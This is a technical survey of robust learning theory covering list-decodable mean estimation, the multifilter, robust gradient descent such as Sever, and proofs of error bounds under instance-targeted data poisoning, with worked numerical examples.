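The set must be this wide even if the data are clean, because clean data with mean 0 look almost the same as data with a slightly different mean and 5% outliers. The outliers can hide the shift in the mean everywhere except in the far tails. With a million examples per coordinate, the first term is about 0.27, while the usual sampling error is 0.001. Halving the first term would take 10²⁴ examples per coordinate.

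Reaching this diameter requires a search over all directions. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a faster method that starts with a robust estimate, then uses linear programming to find weights on the data points that make their moments up to about order m match those of a normal distribution centred at the estimate. The less data it has to downweight, the smaller the set. Its sample size and running time are each d raised to a power of order m, and it adds a term of order 1/√m to the diameter.

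The statistical query (SQ) lower bound shows that this requirement is essentially unavoidable for algorithms that use only averages. The added term shrinks as 1/√m, so halving it means quadrupling m, which raises a requirement of d⁴ to d¹⁶, ignoring constants. Polynomial-time methods do not need to know η to reach an estimation error of order √(d/n) + η, so the learner can have an accurate estimate without being able to show how accurate it is.

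## Learning when most of the data are corrupt

The mean estimators described so far all need a majority of the data to be clean when an adversary can add points. Let α = 1 − η be the clean fraction, and suppose the adversary sees the clean points before adding the rest. If α is one half or less, the adversary has enough points to place a convincing copy of the clean data elsewhere.

Suppose a sample has 10,000 points, of which a fraction α = 10% are clean. The 1,000 clean points come from a normal distribution, and the adversary adds nine more sets of 1,000 from the same distribution, each shifted to a different, distant mean. The sample then has ten clusters that look alike. With more data, a learner could estimate each cluster's mean more precisely but still couldn't tell which cluster is clean. If all ten are equally likely to be the clean one, a learner that names a single mean is right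 one time in ten.

The learner can, however, return all ten means. In *list-decodable learning*, the learner returns at most m answers, and at least one must be within a stated error of the truth. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced this kind of guarantee for clustering in 2008, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant applied it to high-dimensional estimation in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). The term *list-decodable* comes from coding theory, where a decoder may return several possible originals for a badly damaged message.

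A list of nine entries would miss one of the ten clusters, so the list must have at least 1/α entries, and a constant multiple of 1/α is enough. The learner for heavy contamination described earlier returned a single rule, but its guarantee was useful only if some rule fitted most of the sample.

### How close the best entry can be

*List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gives the smallest possible error for the best entry in a list of order 1/α entries. The table omits constants.

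| Clean data | Error of the best entry | At α = 10% | At α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | 1/√α | 3.2 | 100 |
| Bounded average fourth power | α^(−1/4) | 1.8 | 10 |
| Normal, variance 1 in every direction | √log(1/α) | 1.5 | 3.0 |

These errors are larger than a standard deviation, but they do not depend on the number of coordinates d. By comparison, a typical clean point is about 100 standard deviations from the mean when d = 10,000.

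The errors do not shrink as the sample grows, because many tenths of the data may look like clean samples. Suppose each point has 1,000 coordinates, and each coordinate is independently 3.16 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The clean points could be the tenth of the data whose first coordinate is 3.16, or the tenth whose second coordinate is 3.16, and so on. Each of these 1,000 groups has variance at most 1 in every direction, and their means are about 4 apart. If the list has fewer than 1,000 entries, two of the means have the same nearest entry, which is at least 2 away from one of them. There are more such groups when the number of coordinates, d, is larger, so a longer list does not help unless its length grows with d.

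The error can be smaller when the clean data are normal, because the learner knows the whole shape of their distribution. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof for an unlimited sample. A mean is plausible if a normal distribution centred there could make up a fraction α of the data. Suppose some plausible means are all at least 10√log(1/α) apart, and divide space into cells according to which of them is nearest. Each normal distribution has at least half its probability in its own cell, so each cell holds at least α/2 of the data, and there can be at most 2/α such means. The learner can therefore build its list by adding plausible means at least that far from all earlier entries until every plausible mean is within that distance of an entry.

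### The multifilter

Checking every plausible mean would take far too long in high dimensions. The ordinary filter is fast, but it may remove as many clean points as outliers. With 100 clean points and 900 outliers, it could remove all the clean points and leave 800 outliers. It also has no way to determine which points to remove when the data form several similar clusters.

The *multifilter* avoids having to choose by splitting the sample into overlapping parts. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart devised it for normal data, and Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard (2020), in *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering*, extended it to any clean distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction. Somewhat simplified, their version works as follows:

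1. Start with one branch that contains all the points, each with weight 1.
2. Pick a branch and find the direction in which its points vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is at most of order log²(1/α), add the branch's average to the list and close the branch.
4. Otherwise, find the interval that leaves out α/8 of the weight at each end. If the variance near this interval is small, distant points cause the excess, so reduce each point's weight by a share proportional to its squared distance from the interval.
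5. If the variance is large even near the interval, split the branch at a cut t with a margin R. One part keeps the points above t − R and the other keeps the points below t + R, so points near the cut belong to both.
6. Drop any branch with less than α/2 of the original weight. Return to step 2 until no branch is open.

Because the parts can overlap, the number of branches could grow very quickly. To prevent this, the squares of the two parts' weights must sum to at most the square of the branch's weight. For example, a branch of 1,000 points may split into parts of 800 and 600, but not 800 and 700. The squares of all the branches' weights then sum to at most n². Since each branch has a weight of at least αn/2, there are at most 4/α² branches, or 400 at α = 10%. A final step merges the resulting entries into a list whose length is of order 1/α.

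The split must also keep nearly all the clean points in at least one part. Their mean lies on one side of the cut, and the part on that side keeps every clean point within R of the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, this part loses at most a fraction 2/R² of the clean weight. The algorithm allows a split only if each part leaves out at least a fraction 48 log₂(2/α)/R² of the branch's total weight. At α = 10%, the clean points in this part therefore lose weight at less than a hundredth of the overall rate. Step 4 satisfies the same bound.

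At α = 10%, a branch's weight can halve only about four times before the algorithm drops it. Adding up the losses shows that some branch keeps at least three-quarters of the clean weight until it closes. If the average of the clean points in that branch is a distance g from the branch's average, the clean points add at least about 0.75αg² to the branch's variance. That variance is at most of order log²(1/α), so g is at most of order log(1/α)/√α, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible error.

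The learner must supply a value for α. If the value is much too high, step 6 may drop the branch that contains the clean points. If it is too low, the list is longer than necessary.

### Running time

Charikar and colleagues gave the first polynomial-time method for clean data with bounded variance, but it relies on slow general-purpose optimisation. The 2020 multifilter takes about n²d/α² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. It may need up to n rounds, because each round might deal with only one outlier.

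*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) reduced this to about nd/α steps with a method that does not split the sample. It first finds a subspace with on the order of 1/α dimensions that contains most of the difference between the sample average and the true mean, then clusters the points within that subspace, which takes little time.

*Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) removed the factor 1/α from the multifilter's running time. The new version takes about n^(1+c)·d steps for any fixed c > 0. It looks for outliers in several directions at once, which reduces the number of rounds, and it limits the total size of the branches, so each round takes little more time than one pass over the data. For 100,000 points with 1,000 coordinates and α = 1%, the two earlier formulas give 10¹⁷ and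 10¹⁰ steps, and this one gives about 3 × 10⁸ with c = 0.1.

### Smaller errors from higher moments

The multifilter described above checks only variances, so it cannot achieve an error better than 1/√α even on normal data. If the clean points are a fraction α of the sample and lie at distance 1/√α from the rest, they add only about 1 to the variance. They stand out more when the distance is raised to a higher power.

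The 2017 multifilter for normal data therefore also looks for polynomials of degree k that vary too much over the sample. This is harder than checking directions, because a polynomial's expected variation depends on the unknown mean. The algorithm has to test whether that variation could be as large as it appears, and it can sometimes use the test results to split the sample. The error falls to about α^(−1/(2k)), ignoring logarithmic factors, and the running time is (d/α)^(O(k)). At α = 0.01%, moving from k = 1 to k = 2 reduces the error from about 100 to about 10.

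With k of order log(1/α), the error is about log^(3/2)(1/α), close to the limit, but the running time is no longer polynomial in 1/α. Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that, when the number of coordinates d is large enough for the given α, a statistical query (SQ) algorithm with error α^(−1/k) must use either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about d^(−Ω(k)). A polynomial-time algorithm is therefore unlikely to achieve the best possible error.

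Sum-of-squares methods, which rely on certificates that higher moments are small, can also reduce the error below 1/√α. However, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* points out that they need many more samples and much more computation than methods based on variance.

### Longer lists with smaller errors

Even the limit of √log(1/α) is above 1 for small α. Earlier proofs could not go much lower because they relied on finding a subset that overlaps the clean points and has similar moments. For example, the top 10% of a normal sample along some direction overlaps the full sample, but its mean is 1.75 standard deviations from the full sample's mean.

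In November 2025, Chen and colleagues showed that a longer list can bring the error for normal data down to any ε. The list needs

exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

entries, whatever the number of coordinates, and they prove a lower bound of the same form.

A simple attack shows why the list must grow so fast. Suppose α = 10% and half the data come from a standard normal distribution. A clean population whose mean is a short distance s from the centre could be hidden in that half except in its far tail, so the adversary can make that mean plausible by planting a few points there. With the other half of the data, the adversary can do this in many perpendicular directions, creating about 37 plausible means at s = 1, about 3,300 at s = 0.5, and about 37 billion at s = 0.25. If the list has fewer entries than there are plausible means, at least one of those means is 0.7s or more from every entry.

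The proof of the upper bound again divides space into cells around l plausible means at least ε apart. In the simplest case, a point drawn from a normal distribution at their common centre falls into each cell with probability 1/l. Moving the distribution's centre to the cell's mean raises this probability to at least exp(cε√log l)/l, for some constant c, so the l probabilities add up to at least exp(cε√log l). Since each clean population would make up a fraction α of the data, this sum cannot exceed 1/α, and solving for l gives the formula above.

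The algorithm starts with a short list of rough estimates. Near each estimate, it uses high-degree polynomials to find a subspace that passes close to the true mean and whose dimension does not depend on d. It then searches this subspace exhaustively for centres around which some αn points have the moments of a normal distribution.

For a list of length L, the number of steps is d^(O(log L)) plus a term that is doubly exponential in log L, up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in d for fixed α and ε, but far too large to be practical. At α = 10% and ε = 0.5, the first term alone is about d²¹, ignoring constants, or 10⁴² steps for 100 coordinates.

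### Choosing from the list

A list is a poor substitute for a single estimate when a user needs one, especially if the adversary chose nine of its ten entries, but no algorithm can do better without further information. The list still narrows an unlimited range of possible means to ten, and a user can check whether one decision would be acceptable under all of them. For some tasks the guarantee is even weaker. Charikar and colleagues note that their general error bound guarantees essentially nothing for linear classification, because a classifier that ignores the data meets it.

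A learner can use a little trusted data to choose among the entries in the list. In *semi-verified learning*, which Charikar and colleagues introduced, the learner also receives a few points known to come from the clean distribution. To compare two entries, it can project these points onto the line through both and check which entry the projections are closer to. About log m trusted points are enough to choose among m entries.

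With 10,000 coordinates, the average of five trusted points is about 45 from the true mean. At α = 10%, the best entry on the list is about 3 from it, ignoring constants, and a few trusted points can identify that entry or one nearly as good. Longer lists need only slightly more trusted data. For an error of ε = 0.5 with a high-accuracy list, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives about 85 trusted points. A learner that uses only trusted data would need about 40,000.

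Conversely, if k trusted points are enough for some task, a learner with no trusted points can draw about (1/α)^k random groups of k points from the untrusted data and list the answer computed from each. At least one group probably contains only clean points. For k = 3 and α = 10%, the list has about 1,000 answers.

Meister and Valiant (2017) show in *A Data Prism* how small the clean fraction can be when each source supplies several answers. Suppose a company asked each customer to rate r products, chosen at random from 1,000, as good or bad. The company now wants the students' opinions, but the survey did not record who was a student. If the students all agree and make up more than 1/2^r of the customers, a few new answers from known students are enough to recover nearly all their ratings. For r = 10, the threshold is 1 in 1,024.

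For any r products, there are 2^r possible patterns of ratings. The students' pattern has a share above 1/2^r, so at least one other pattern has a share below 1/2^r, and the learner can rule it out. The rating lists that remain possible therefore lack at least one pattern on every set of r products, so their VC dimension is below r. The number of trusted answers needed then depends on r and the target error, but not on the number of products. If the students' share is exactly 1/2^r, the other customers can make all patterns equally common, and the survey contains no information about the students.

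However, the survey must be enormous because the learner needs enough ratings of every set of r products. In this example, Meister and Valiant require more than 1,000^r customers, which is a million for r = 2 and 10³⁰ for r = 10.

### When every entry is an answer

Clustering uses the whole list. Suppose the data come from k equally large groups. Any group can be treated as the clean data and the others as contamination, so a list for α = 1/k must contain an entry near every group's mean. The learner can then assign each point to the nearest entry and merge entries that belong to the same group.

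This works if the means are far enough apart compared with the error of the list. For groups with variance at most 1 in every direction, the 2021 method of Diakonikolas and colleagues correctly clusters 99% of the points when the means are √k apart, up to logarithmic factors. Accurate clustering is impossible at much smaller distances without further assumptions. The method also tolerates outliers if they are few compared with the smallest group.

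For k normal groups with equal variance in every direction, the higher-moment multifilter reduces the required distance to about k^c for any fixed c > 0, in polynomial time. The previous best was about k^(1/4), and no method that uses a polynomial number of samples can reduce the distance below order √log k. For 100 groups, the previous best is about 3.2 and the lower limit is about 2.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

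With more outliers, the learner may no longer recover the exact groups. Charikar and colleagues point out that an adversary can place a false cluster very close to a real one. The learner must then either merge the two or risk cutting the real cluster in half.

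## Training by gradient descent when some data are corrupt

Linear regression, support vector machines and neural networks all learn by choosing parameters that make an average loss small. The loss measures how badly the model fits one example, for instance by the squared difference between its prediction and the correct response. *Gradient descent* starts from initial parameters and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest. That direction is the opposite of the *gradient*, the vector of the average loss's rates of change with respect to each parameter.

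The gradient of the average loss is the mean of the gradients of the individual examples. Corrupt examples can move that mean by any amount, so the learner can replace it with a robust estimate. At a fixed setting w of the d parameters, the gradients of clean examples are independent draws from a distribution whose mean is the gradient of the *true loss*, the expected loss on a new clean example. If this distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction, the filter described earlier estimates the gradient of the true loss to within order σ√η under nasty noise, given enough data.

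*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2019) analysed gradient descent with a robust gradient estimator at every step. Adarsh Prasad and colleagues independently developed a similar method, which adapts the estimator of Lai and colleagues for Huber contamination (Marchis and Loh, 2025, *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation*).

### From gradient error to final loss

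Suppose every estimated gradient is within Δ of the true one. Descent can stall where the estimate is zero, and the true gradient there may have length up to Δ. How far the loss at that point is above its minimum, called the excess loss, depends on the shape of the loss function.

A *convex* loss never falls below any of its tangents, so the excess loss at a setting w is at most the length of the gradient at w times the distance from w to the minimum. If no two permitted settings are more than D apart, a learner that stalls where the gradient has length at most Δ has excess loss at most ΔD. Gao, Lowy and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization*, bound the excess loss for a whole run of T steps. If the true gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the average of the settings visited has excess loss at most βD²/(2T) + ΔD, where extra steps shrink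 only the first term.

The damage is smaller if the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction. The gradient's length is then at least m times the distance to the minimum, so a learner that stalls is within Δ/m of it and has an excess loss of at most Δ²/(2m).

With σ = 1 and η = 1%, the gradient error Δ is about 0.1, ignoring constants. If D = 10, the excess loss can reach 1 for a convex loss, but only 0.005 for a strongly convex one with m = 1. Quadrupling η doubles the figure for the convex loss and quadruples the figure for the strongly convex one. Marchis and Loh show that adding momentum, a standard way to speed up descent, reduces the number of steps by only a constant factor when the loss is strongly convex.

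### One corrupt example in linear regression

In linear regression with a single input x, the model predicts wx. If the loss is ½(wx − y)², the gradient for one example is x(wx − y). Suppose 999 clean examples have inputs of +1 or −1, and each response is 2x plus noise of variance 1. The adversary supplies one more example, with x = 1,000 and y = −2,000.

At w = 0, the clean gradients average about −2, so the learner would increase w if all the data were clean. The false example's gradient is 2,000,000, which raises the overall average to about 1,998, so the learner decreases w instead. Training ends near w = −2 rather than w = 2. The filter would remove the false example at the first step, because its gradient is about 2,000,000 away from the others, whose standard deviation is about 1. The average would then return to about −2, and training would end near w = 2.

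Once training has finished, the false example stands out by its gradient but not by its loss. At w = −2, the model's predictions are off by about 4 on both the false example and the clean ones. The gradients must sum to zero where training ends, so the false example's gradient has to balance the other 999. It is about 4,000, while a typical clean gradient is about −4.

The same balance holds for larger numbers of outliers. If the average clean gradient has length g when training ends, the average outlier gradient must have length about g/η and point in the opposite direction. As in mean estimation, outliers that far away raise the variance, so a variance of at most σ² limits g to order σ√η.

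### Sever: train first, then filter

Diakonikolas and colleagues built an algorithm called Sever on this idea:

1. Train the model in the usual way on the current examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained setting and subtract the average gradient.
3. Score these centred gradients as the filter scores points, by their squared length along the direction in which they vary most.
4. If the average score is below a threshold of order σ², stop and return the model. Otherwise, remove every example that scores above a random cut-off and go back to step 1.

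With probability at least 90%, the true gradient at the final model has length at most of order σ√η, plus any error left by the ordinary training.

Diakonikolas and colleagues preferred filtering after each training run, as Sever does, to filtering at every step for practical reasons. When they filtered repeatedly without restoring the removed points, most runs of the filter removed nothing. Each filter run also processes the whole dataset, while a step of stochastic gradient descent uses only a few examples. Sever often needs only a few training runs, and users can keep their existing optimised training software.

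The experiments used linear models and removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each round. One drug-design dataset had 4,084 examples with 410 coordinates each. With 10% added outliers, Sever's mean squared error on test data was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 for training on the original data. The other methods removed examples with, for instance, large losses or unusual inputs. Most did worse than removing nothing because they mainly discarded clean examples.

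The second task was to detect spam among emails from the company Enron, using 4,137 training examples. The error without outliers was 3%. Under the attacks tried with 1% outliers, Sever's error was at most 7.3%, while the other methods had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3% outliers, Sever's error rose to 13.5% in the worst case. Some outliers were missed because the model already classified them correctly, which made their gradients zero. Removing other outliers changed the model and made these detectable, and a third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

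These tests included attacks tuned against Sever, but the attacks only added examples and came from fixed families. The experimenters also used the clean data to choose how strongly to penalise large parameters and the known corruption rate to decide how many examples to remove, although a user with corrupt data would have neither.

### The best possible rate for convex losses

Because Sever never restores an example it has removed, its guarantee needs a single large set of clean examples whose gradients behave well at every parameter setting. Gao and colleagues show that obtaining such a set may require a lot of data. If no clean gradient is farther than L from the true one, their bound on the sample size is of order dL²/(ησ²) + dL⁴/σ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The second term corrects a mistake in the original analysis of Sever. If every coordinate of a clean gradient differs from its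 mean by σ, then L = σ√d, and the formula gives about 1.1 billion examples for d = 1,000 and η = 1%.

Their own method needs only about d/η examples, or 100,000 in this case. It estimates the gradient again at every step, so it can rely on different clean examples at different settings. The settings it visits still depend on the data, so a guarantee for one setting chosen in advance is not enough. The method therefore rounds the current setting to the nearest point of a fine grid and estimates the gradient there.

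The estimator now has to work only at the grid points. Their number is exponential in d, but requiring accuracy at all of them adds only about σ√(d/n) to the error, up to logarithmic factors. Rounding to the grid adds little further error if the true gradient changes gradually with the parameters.

The resulting excess loss is of order

Dσ(√η + √(d/n)),

again up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the true loss is convex, that its gradient changes gradually, and that clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction at every permitted setting. It puts no limit on how steep or jagged the loss of an individual example may be.

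No algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The √(d/n) term is necessary even with clean data, and the √η term follows from the limit on estimating a mean when only the variance is bounded. Let the loss be −wx, with w between −D/2 and D/2, so that the best w is D/2 if the mean of x is positive and −D/2 if it is negative. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a rare large value, that x is usually 0 but with probability 1% is 10 in one case and −10 in the other. The means are then 0.1 and −0.1.

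At η = 1%, the adversary can make the two cases look identical. For any w the learner picks, the excess losses in the two cases add up to 0.1D, so at least one is 0.05D or more. Gao and colleagues' proof compares a positive mean with a mean of zero. This is not sufficient, because every w is optimal when the mean is zero, so the learner can safely choose the upper end. Using two opposite means fixes the proof.

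### When clean gradients vary too much

With squared loss, no single bound on the gradient variance holds for every value of w. With one normally distributed input of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the clean gradients at distance r from the best w have variance 2r² + 1, which is 201 at r = 10. But the true gradient also grows with distance. At η = 1% and r = 10, the gradient error is about 1.4, ignoring constants, while the true gradient is 10, so the step still moves toward the best w. The learner keeps approaching the best w until noise accounts for most of the remaining error, which is of order √η.

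This requires the inputs to have finite fourth moments. If their tails are too heavy for that, the clean gradients have infinite variance at every w except the best one. Even when the variance is finite, σ² must bound it in the direction where it is largest. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest, and Sever's guarantee does not exploit this.

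### When the test data also differ

A model may be used on a population that differs from the clean training population. *Distributionally robust optimisation* addresses this by minimising the largest average loss over all distributions close to the clean one. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, extended it to training data with nasty noise. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

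Suppose the loss is a convex function of a linear score w·x and changes by at most ζ per unit of score, as the hinge loss, logistic loss and absolute error do. If the distribution can shift by up to ρ, the worst average loss equals the average loss on the true distribution plus ρζ times the length of w, so the learner only needs to add that last term as a penalty. Squared loss does not qualify, because moving a tiny share of the points very far can make its average arbitrarily large.

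These losses also remove the need for a grid. An example's gradient is its input times a number of size at most ζ, and a stable set of clean inputs stays stable when each input is multiplied by any such number. The same set of clean examples therefore has stable gradients at every w, whatever the labels. With about d/η examples, the excess loss is at most of order σζ√η times the length of the best w, where σ² now bounds the variance of the inputs.

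Earlier work treated outliers as another kind of distribution shift and guarded against the worst case. Li and colleagues show that this can give outliers more influence, because when there is no real shift, it roughly amounts to training on the fraction 1 − η of examples with the highest losses.

### A good starting point for non-convex losses

When the loss is not convex, a small gradient does not imply a small loss. In a *single-index model*, the response is f(w*·x) plus noise, where f is a known function and the learner must find the unit vector w*. If f squares its input, as in some imaging problems, every example's gradient is zero at w = 0. A robust gradient estimate is exact there, but descent never leaves w = 0, which is useless as an estimate of w*.

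Das, Chatterjee and Batra (2026), in *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes*, solve this problem for normally distributed inputs and a broad class of functions f. They prove that the loss is strongly convex within a distance of w* that does not shrink as d grows. To get inside that region, the learner multiplies each input by its response and uses a robust method to find the direction in which the products have the largest average square. This estimates w*, up to sign, with an error of order η^(1/4).

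Robust gradient descent then starts from this estimate and reduces the error to order σ√η, where σ² is the variance of the noise. At η = 0.01% and σ = 1, the error falls from about 0.1 to about 0.01, ignoring constants. For a fixed η, the sample size is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors. The class includes GELU and Swish, two activation functions common in large language models.

### Deep networks

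None of these theorems shows that a deep network trained on corrupt data will be accurate. Sever's guarantee covers non-convex losses, but it ensures only that the true gradient is small. Its conditions are also hard to meet for a large network. The gradient has one coordinate per parameter, so with a billion parameters and η = 1%, the d/η rule from the convex case would require 100 billion examples. Fewer might be enough if the gradients vary in only a few directions.

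A large network may also fit every training example perfectly, including the false ones. With squared loss, all the gradients are then zero, so Sever stops without removing anything. In the spam experiment, removing the outliers found in the first round revealed others, but that can't happen if the first round finds none.

Filtering at every step avoids this problem because it acts before the network has fitted the false examples. If the clean gradients have bounded variance at the current parameters, the step is approximately right for a deep network too. However, the result of many such steps still depends on the starting point. Das and colleagues control the starting point only for a single unit whose inputs are normally distributed. In a deep network, the inputs to later units depend on the parameters of earlier ones, so the proof of a convex region does not apply.

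## Attacks aimed at one test point

The guarantees so far limit a learner's average error on new points, but an attacker may care about only one of those points. For example, a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data only needs the wrong decision on their own application.

In *instance-targeted poisoning*, the adversary knows which point the learner will have to label:

1. Draw n clean examples and one test example from D.
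2. The adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to ηn of the n examples.
3. The learner trains on the result, without knowing the test point, and then labels it.

The *adversarial risk* is the probability of drawing a sample and a test point for which some permitted change to the sample makes the learner's label wrong. The adversary acts as in the nasty noise model, but with a fixed budget, and knows the test point in advance.

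### Why a low average error gives no protection

Suppose 1,000 patient records cover 100 disorders, with 10 records each, and the learner labels each disorder by majority vote. At η = 1%, the adversary can change 10 records. Reversing one vote takes six false labels, so an adversary that does not know the test point can reverse only one of the 100 votes, and the average error is about 1%. An adversary that knows who the next patient is can change six labels for that patient's disorder. This works for every patient, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

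The adversarial risk allows a different corrupted sample for each test point, whereas the average error measures how a single corrupted sample affects all test points. The adversarial risk is at most the error on clean data plus the probability that the adversary can change the learner's answer. A learner therefore has to be both accurate and stable. Stability alone is not enough, since a learner that always answers "no" is perfectly stable but learns nothing from the data.

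### Partition and vote

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) proves that any class learnable from clean data stays learnable if the corrupted fraction tends to zero as the sample grows. The learner splits the sample into blocks, trains one rule on each and takes a majority vote, so each false example can spoil only one block.

If the adversary can replace b of the n examples, the learner uses √(bn) blocks of √(n/b) examples each. With a million examples and b = 100, that makes 10,000 blocks of 100. At most 100 blocks, or 1%, contain false examples. If the vote at some test point is wrong, at least 49% of the rules would have been wrong there even without the attack. If the rules have an average error of 2%, this can happen at no more than 2/49, or about 4%, of test points. As b/n falls, the blocks grow and the share of them containing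 false examples shrinks, so the adversarial risk tends to zero.

An adversary that can also reorder the sample could shift every example by one place and so alter every block. To prevent this, the learner assigns each example to a block using a random function of the example's content instead of its position.

A simpler method trains a single rule on 100 examples picked at random from the million. The chance that these include a false example is at most 1%. The new learner is proper if the original learner is. The method works only if the adversary does not know which examples the learner will pick.

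### When the corrupted fraction stays constant

Gao and colleagues also proved that an adversary with any constant rate η, however small, can defeat every learner of half-spaces whose error on clean data tends to zero. In their example, the clean points lie on two parallel circles, the upper labeled "yes" and the lower labeled "no". The adversary reverses the labels on a short arc around the test point and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. A tilted half-space fits the altered data perfectly, so the learner receives what looks like a clean sample labeled by that half-space. If it learns that half-space accurately, it gets the test point wrong. The same attack works at every test point, so the adversarial risk approaches 100%.

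In experiments by Gao and colleagues, convolutional neural networks were more accurate than simpler models on clean data but more vulnerable to targeted attacks, and two standard forms of regularisation did not help. The researchers suggest that models that fit their training data closely may be easier to attack at a chosen point.

A learner can avoid the half-space attack by giving up some accuracy on clean data. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved that the lowest achievable adversarial risk is of order Vη when some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly. Their learner also partitions and votes, but each block has about 1/(7η) examples regardless of the sample size. Most blocks therefore contain no example from the reversed arcs, but the learner's clean error stops shrinking as the sample grows.

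The upper bound follows by counting. There are about 7ηn blocks, and the adversary can spoil at most ηn of them, which is no more than a sixth after rounding. Each block's rule comes from an algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth whose expected error on k clean examples is at most V/(k + 1), or about 7Vη here. The vote is wrong only if at least half the rules are wrong, so at least a third would have been wrong without the attack. This can happen for at most a fraction 3 × 7Vη = 21Vη of test points. Hanneke and colleagues count more loosely and state the bound as 42Vη.

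For the lower bound, take V points that the class shatters. Give all but one of them probability η/2 each, and choose all the labels by coin toss. Each of these rare points appears about ηn/2 times in the sample, so the adversary is usually allowed to relabel every copy. If the test point is rare, the adversary labels all its copies "yes", whatever the correct label is. The data then contain no information about the correct label, so the learner is wrong half the time.

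For example, with V = 101 and η = 0.1%, the 100 rare points have a total probability of 5%. In a sample of 10,000, each rare point appears about five times, and the adversary can change ten examples. The forced error is about 2.5%. If the adversary did not know the test point, the limit for fixed classifiers would be 2η = 0.2%, which does not grow with V.

Knowing the distribution can help the learner. Gao and colleagues consider points distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions, labelled by a half-space whose boundary passes through the centre. They show that the adversary needs a corruption rate of order 1/√d to keep the risk from vanishing. A typical point lies about 1/√d from the boundary, so the adversary must tilt the boundary by about that angle, which reverses a similar fraction of the labels. Ignoring constants, the required rate in 10,000 dimensions is about 1%, compared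 with about 0.01% when the distribution can be arbitrary.

### Certificates and proper rules

The vote also yields a *certificate*, which is a number of changes too small to alter a given prediction. If 60 of 70 blocks vote "yes" and 10 vote "no", the adversary would have to reverse 25 votes to create a tie. Each changed example affects only one block, so 24 changes cannot alter the answer. Finding the largest valid certificate could require checking every possible altered sample, but this one requires only counting the votes. The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct.

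A majority vote of half-spaces is usually not a half-space. Hanneke and colleagues use the *projection number* of a class to return a single half-space. This is the smallest k such that, for any collection of rules from the class, some rule in the class matches the majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of the collected rules are in the minority. For half-spaces, k = V.

The proper learner therefore needs nearly all the blocks to agree, not just a majority. To keep the share of spoiled blocks below about 1/(4V), it must use more and smaller blocks, which makes each rule less accurate. The resulting bound is 20V³η. With V = 10 and a corruption rate η of one in a million, this bound is 2%, while the improper learner's bound of 42Vη is 0.04%. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether a proper learner can do better.

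### The poisoned coin

If no rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly, partition-and-vote still has adversarial risk of order OPT + Vη, where OPT is the lowest clean error in the class. However, the proven bound multiplies OPT by a constant greater than 1, and Hanneke and colleagues show that this constant must be at least 2 for a deterministic learner.

Their proof uses a class with two rules and a distribution on a single point, so each label is like a coin toss. The adversary chooses the coin's bias in advance. It then sees n tosses plus one more, and alters up to ηn of the first n. The learner sees the first n tosses after these changes and has to predict the last one.

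Suppose the coin is fair and the learner predicts the majority result. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads is almost always within 200 of 5,000. The adversary can therefore produce a majority for whichever answer is wrong by changing just over 200 tosses, or about 2%. The learner then fails almost every time, although OPT is only 50%. The fraction the adversary must change shrinks as the sample grows, and is about 0.2% for a million tosses.

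Every deterministic learner has this weakness at some bias. It must predict heads if all the tosses are heads, and tails if all are tails. Its probability of predicting heads varies continuously with the bias, so at some bias it is exactly one half. A theorem by Michel Talagrand then implies that the adversary can make the learner answer wrongly on nearly every sequence of tosses by changing a small multiple of √n tosses. The error is close to 100% and OPT is at most 50%, which gives the factor of 2.

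### What randomness achieves

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that randomised learners avoid this factor. The lowest excess error over OPT that they can guarantee is of order √(Vη), up to logarithmic factors.

For a single coin, the learner can take the majority of about 1/η randomly chosen tosses. At η = 0.1%, these 1,000 tosses include one false toss on average. One toss changes the majority only if the others are almost evenly split, which happens about 2.5% of the time with a fair coin. Using 1,000 tosses instead of all of them raises the error rate by at most about half a percentage point. The total increase in error is of order √η, or about 3 percentage points.

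No learner can do much better. Let F(p) be the probability that a learner predicts heads after seeing clean tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and let η = 0.01%, so that √η = 1%. When p is 51%, predicting tails adds 2 percentage points to the error. To keep its excess error on clean data within 0.5 points, the learner needs F(51%) ≥ 3/4 and, by symmetry, F(49%) ≤ 1/4.

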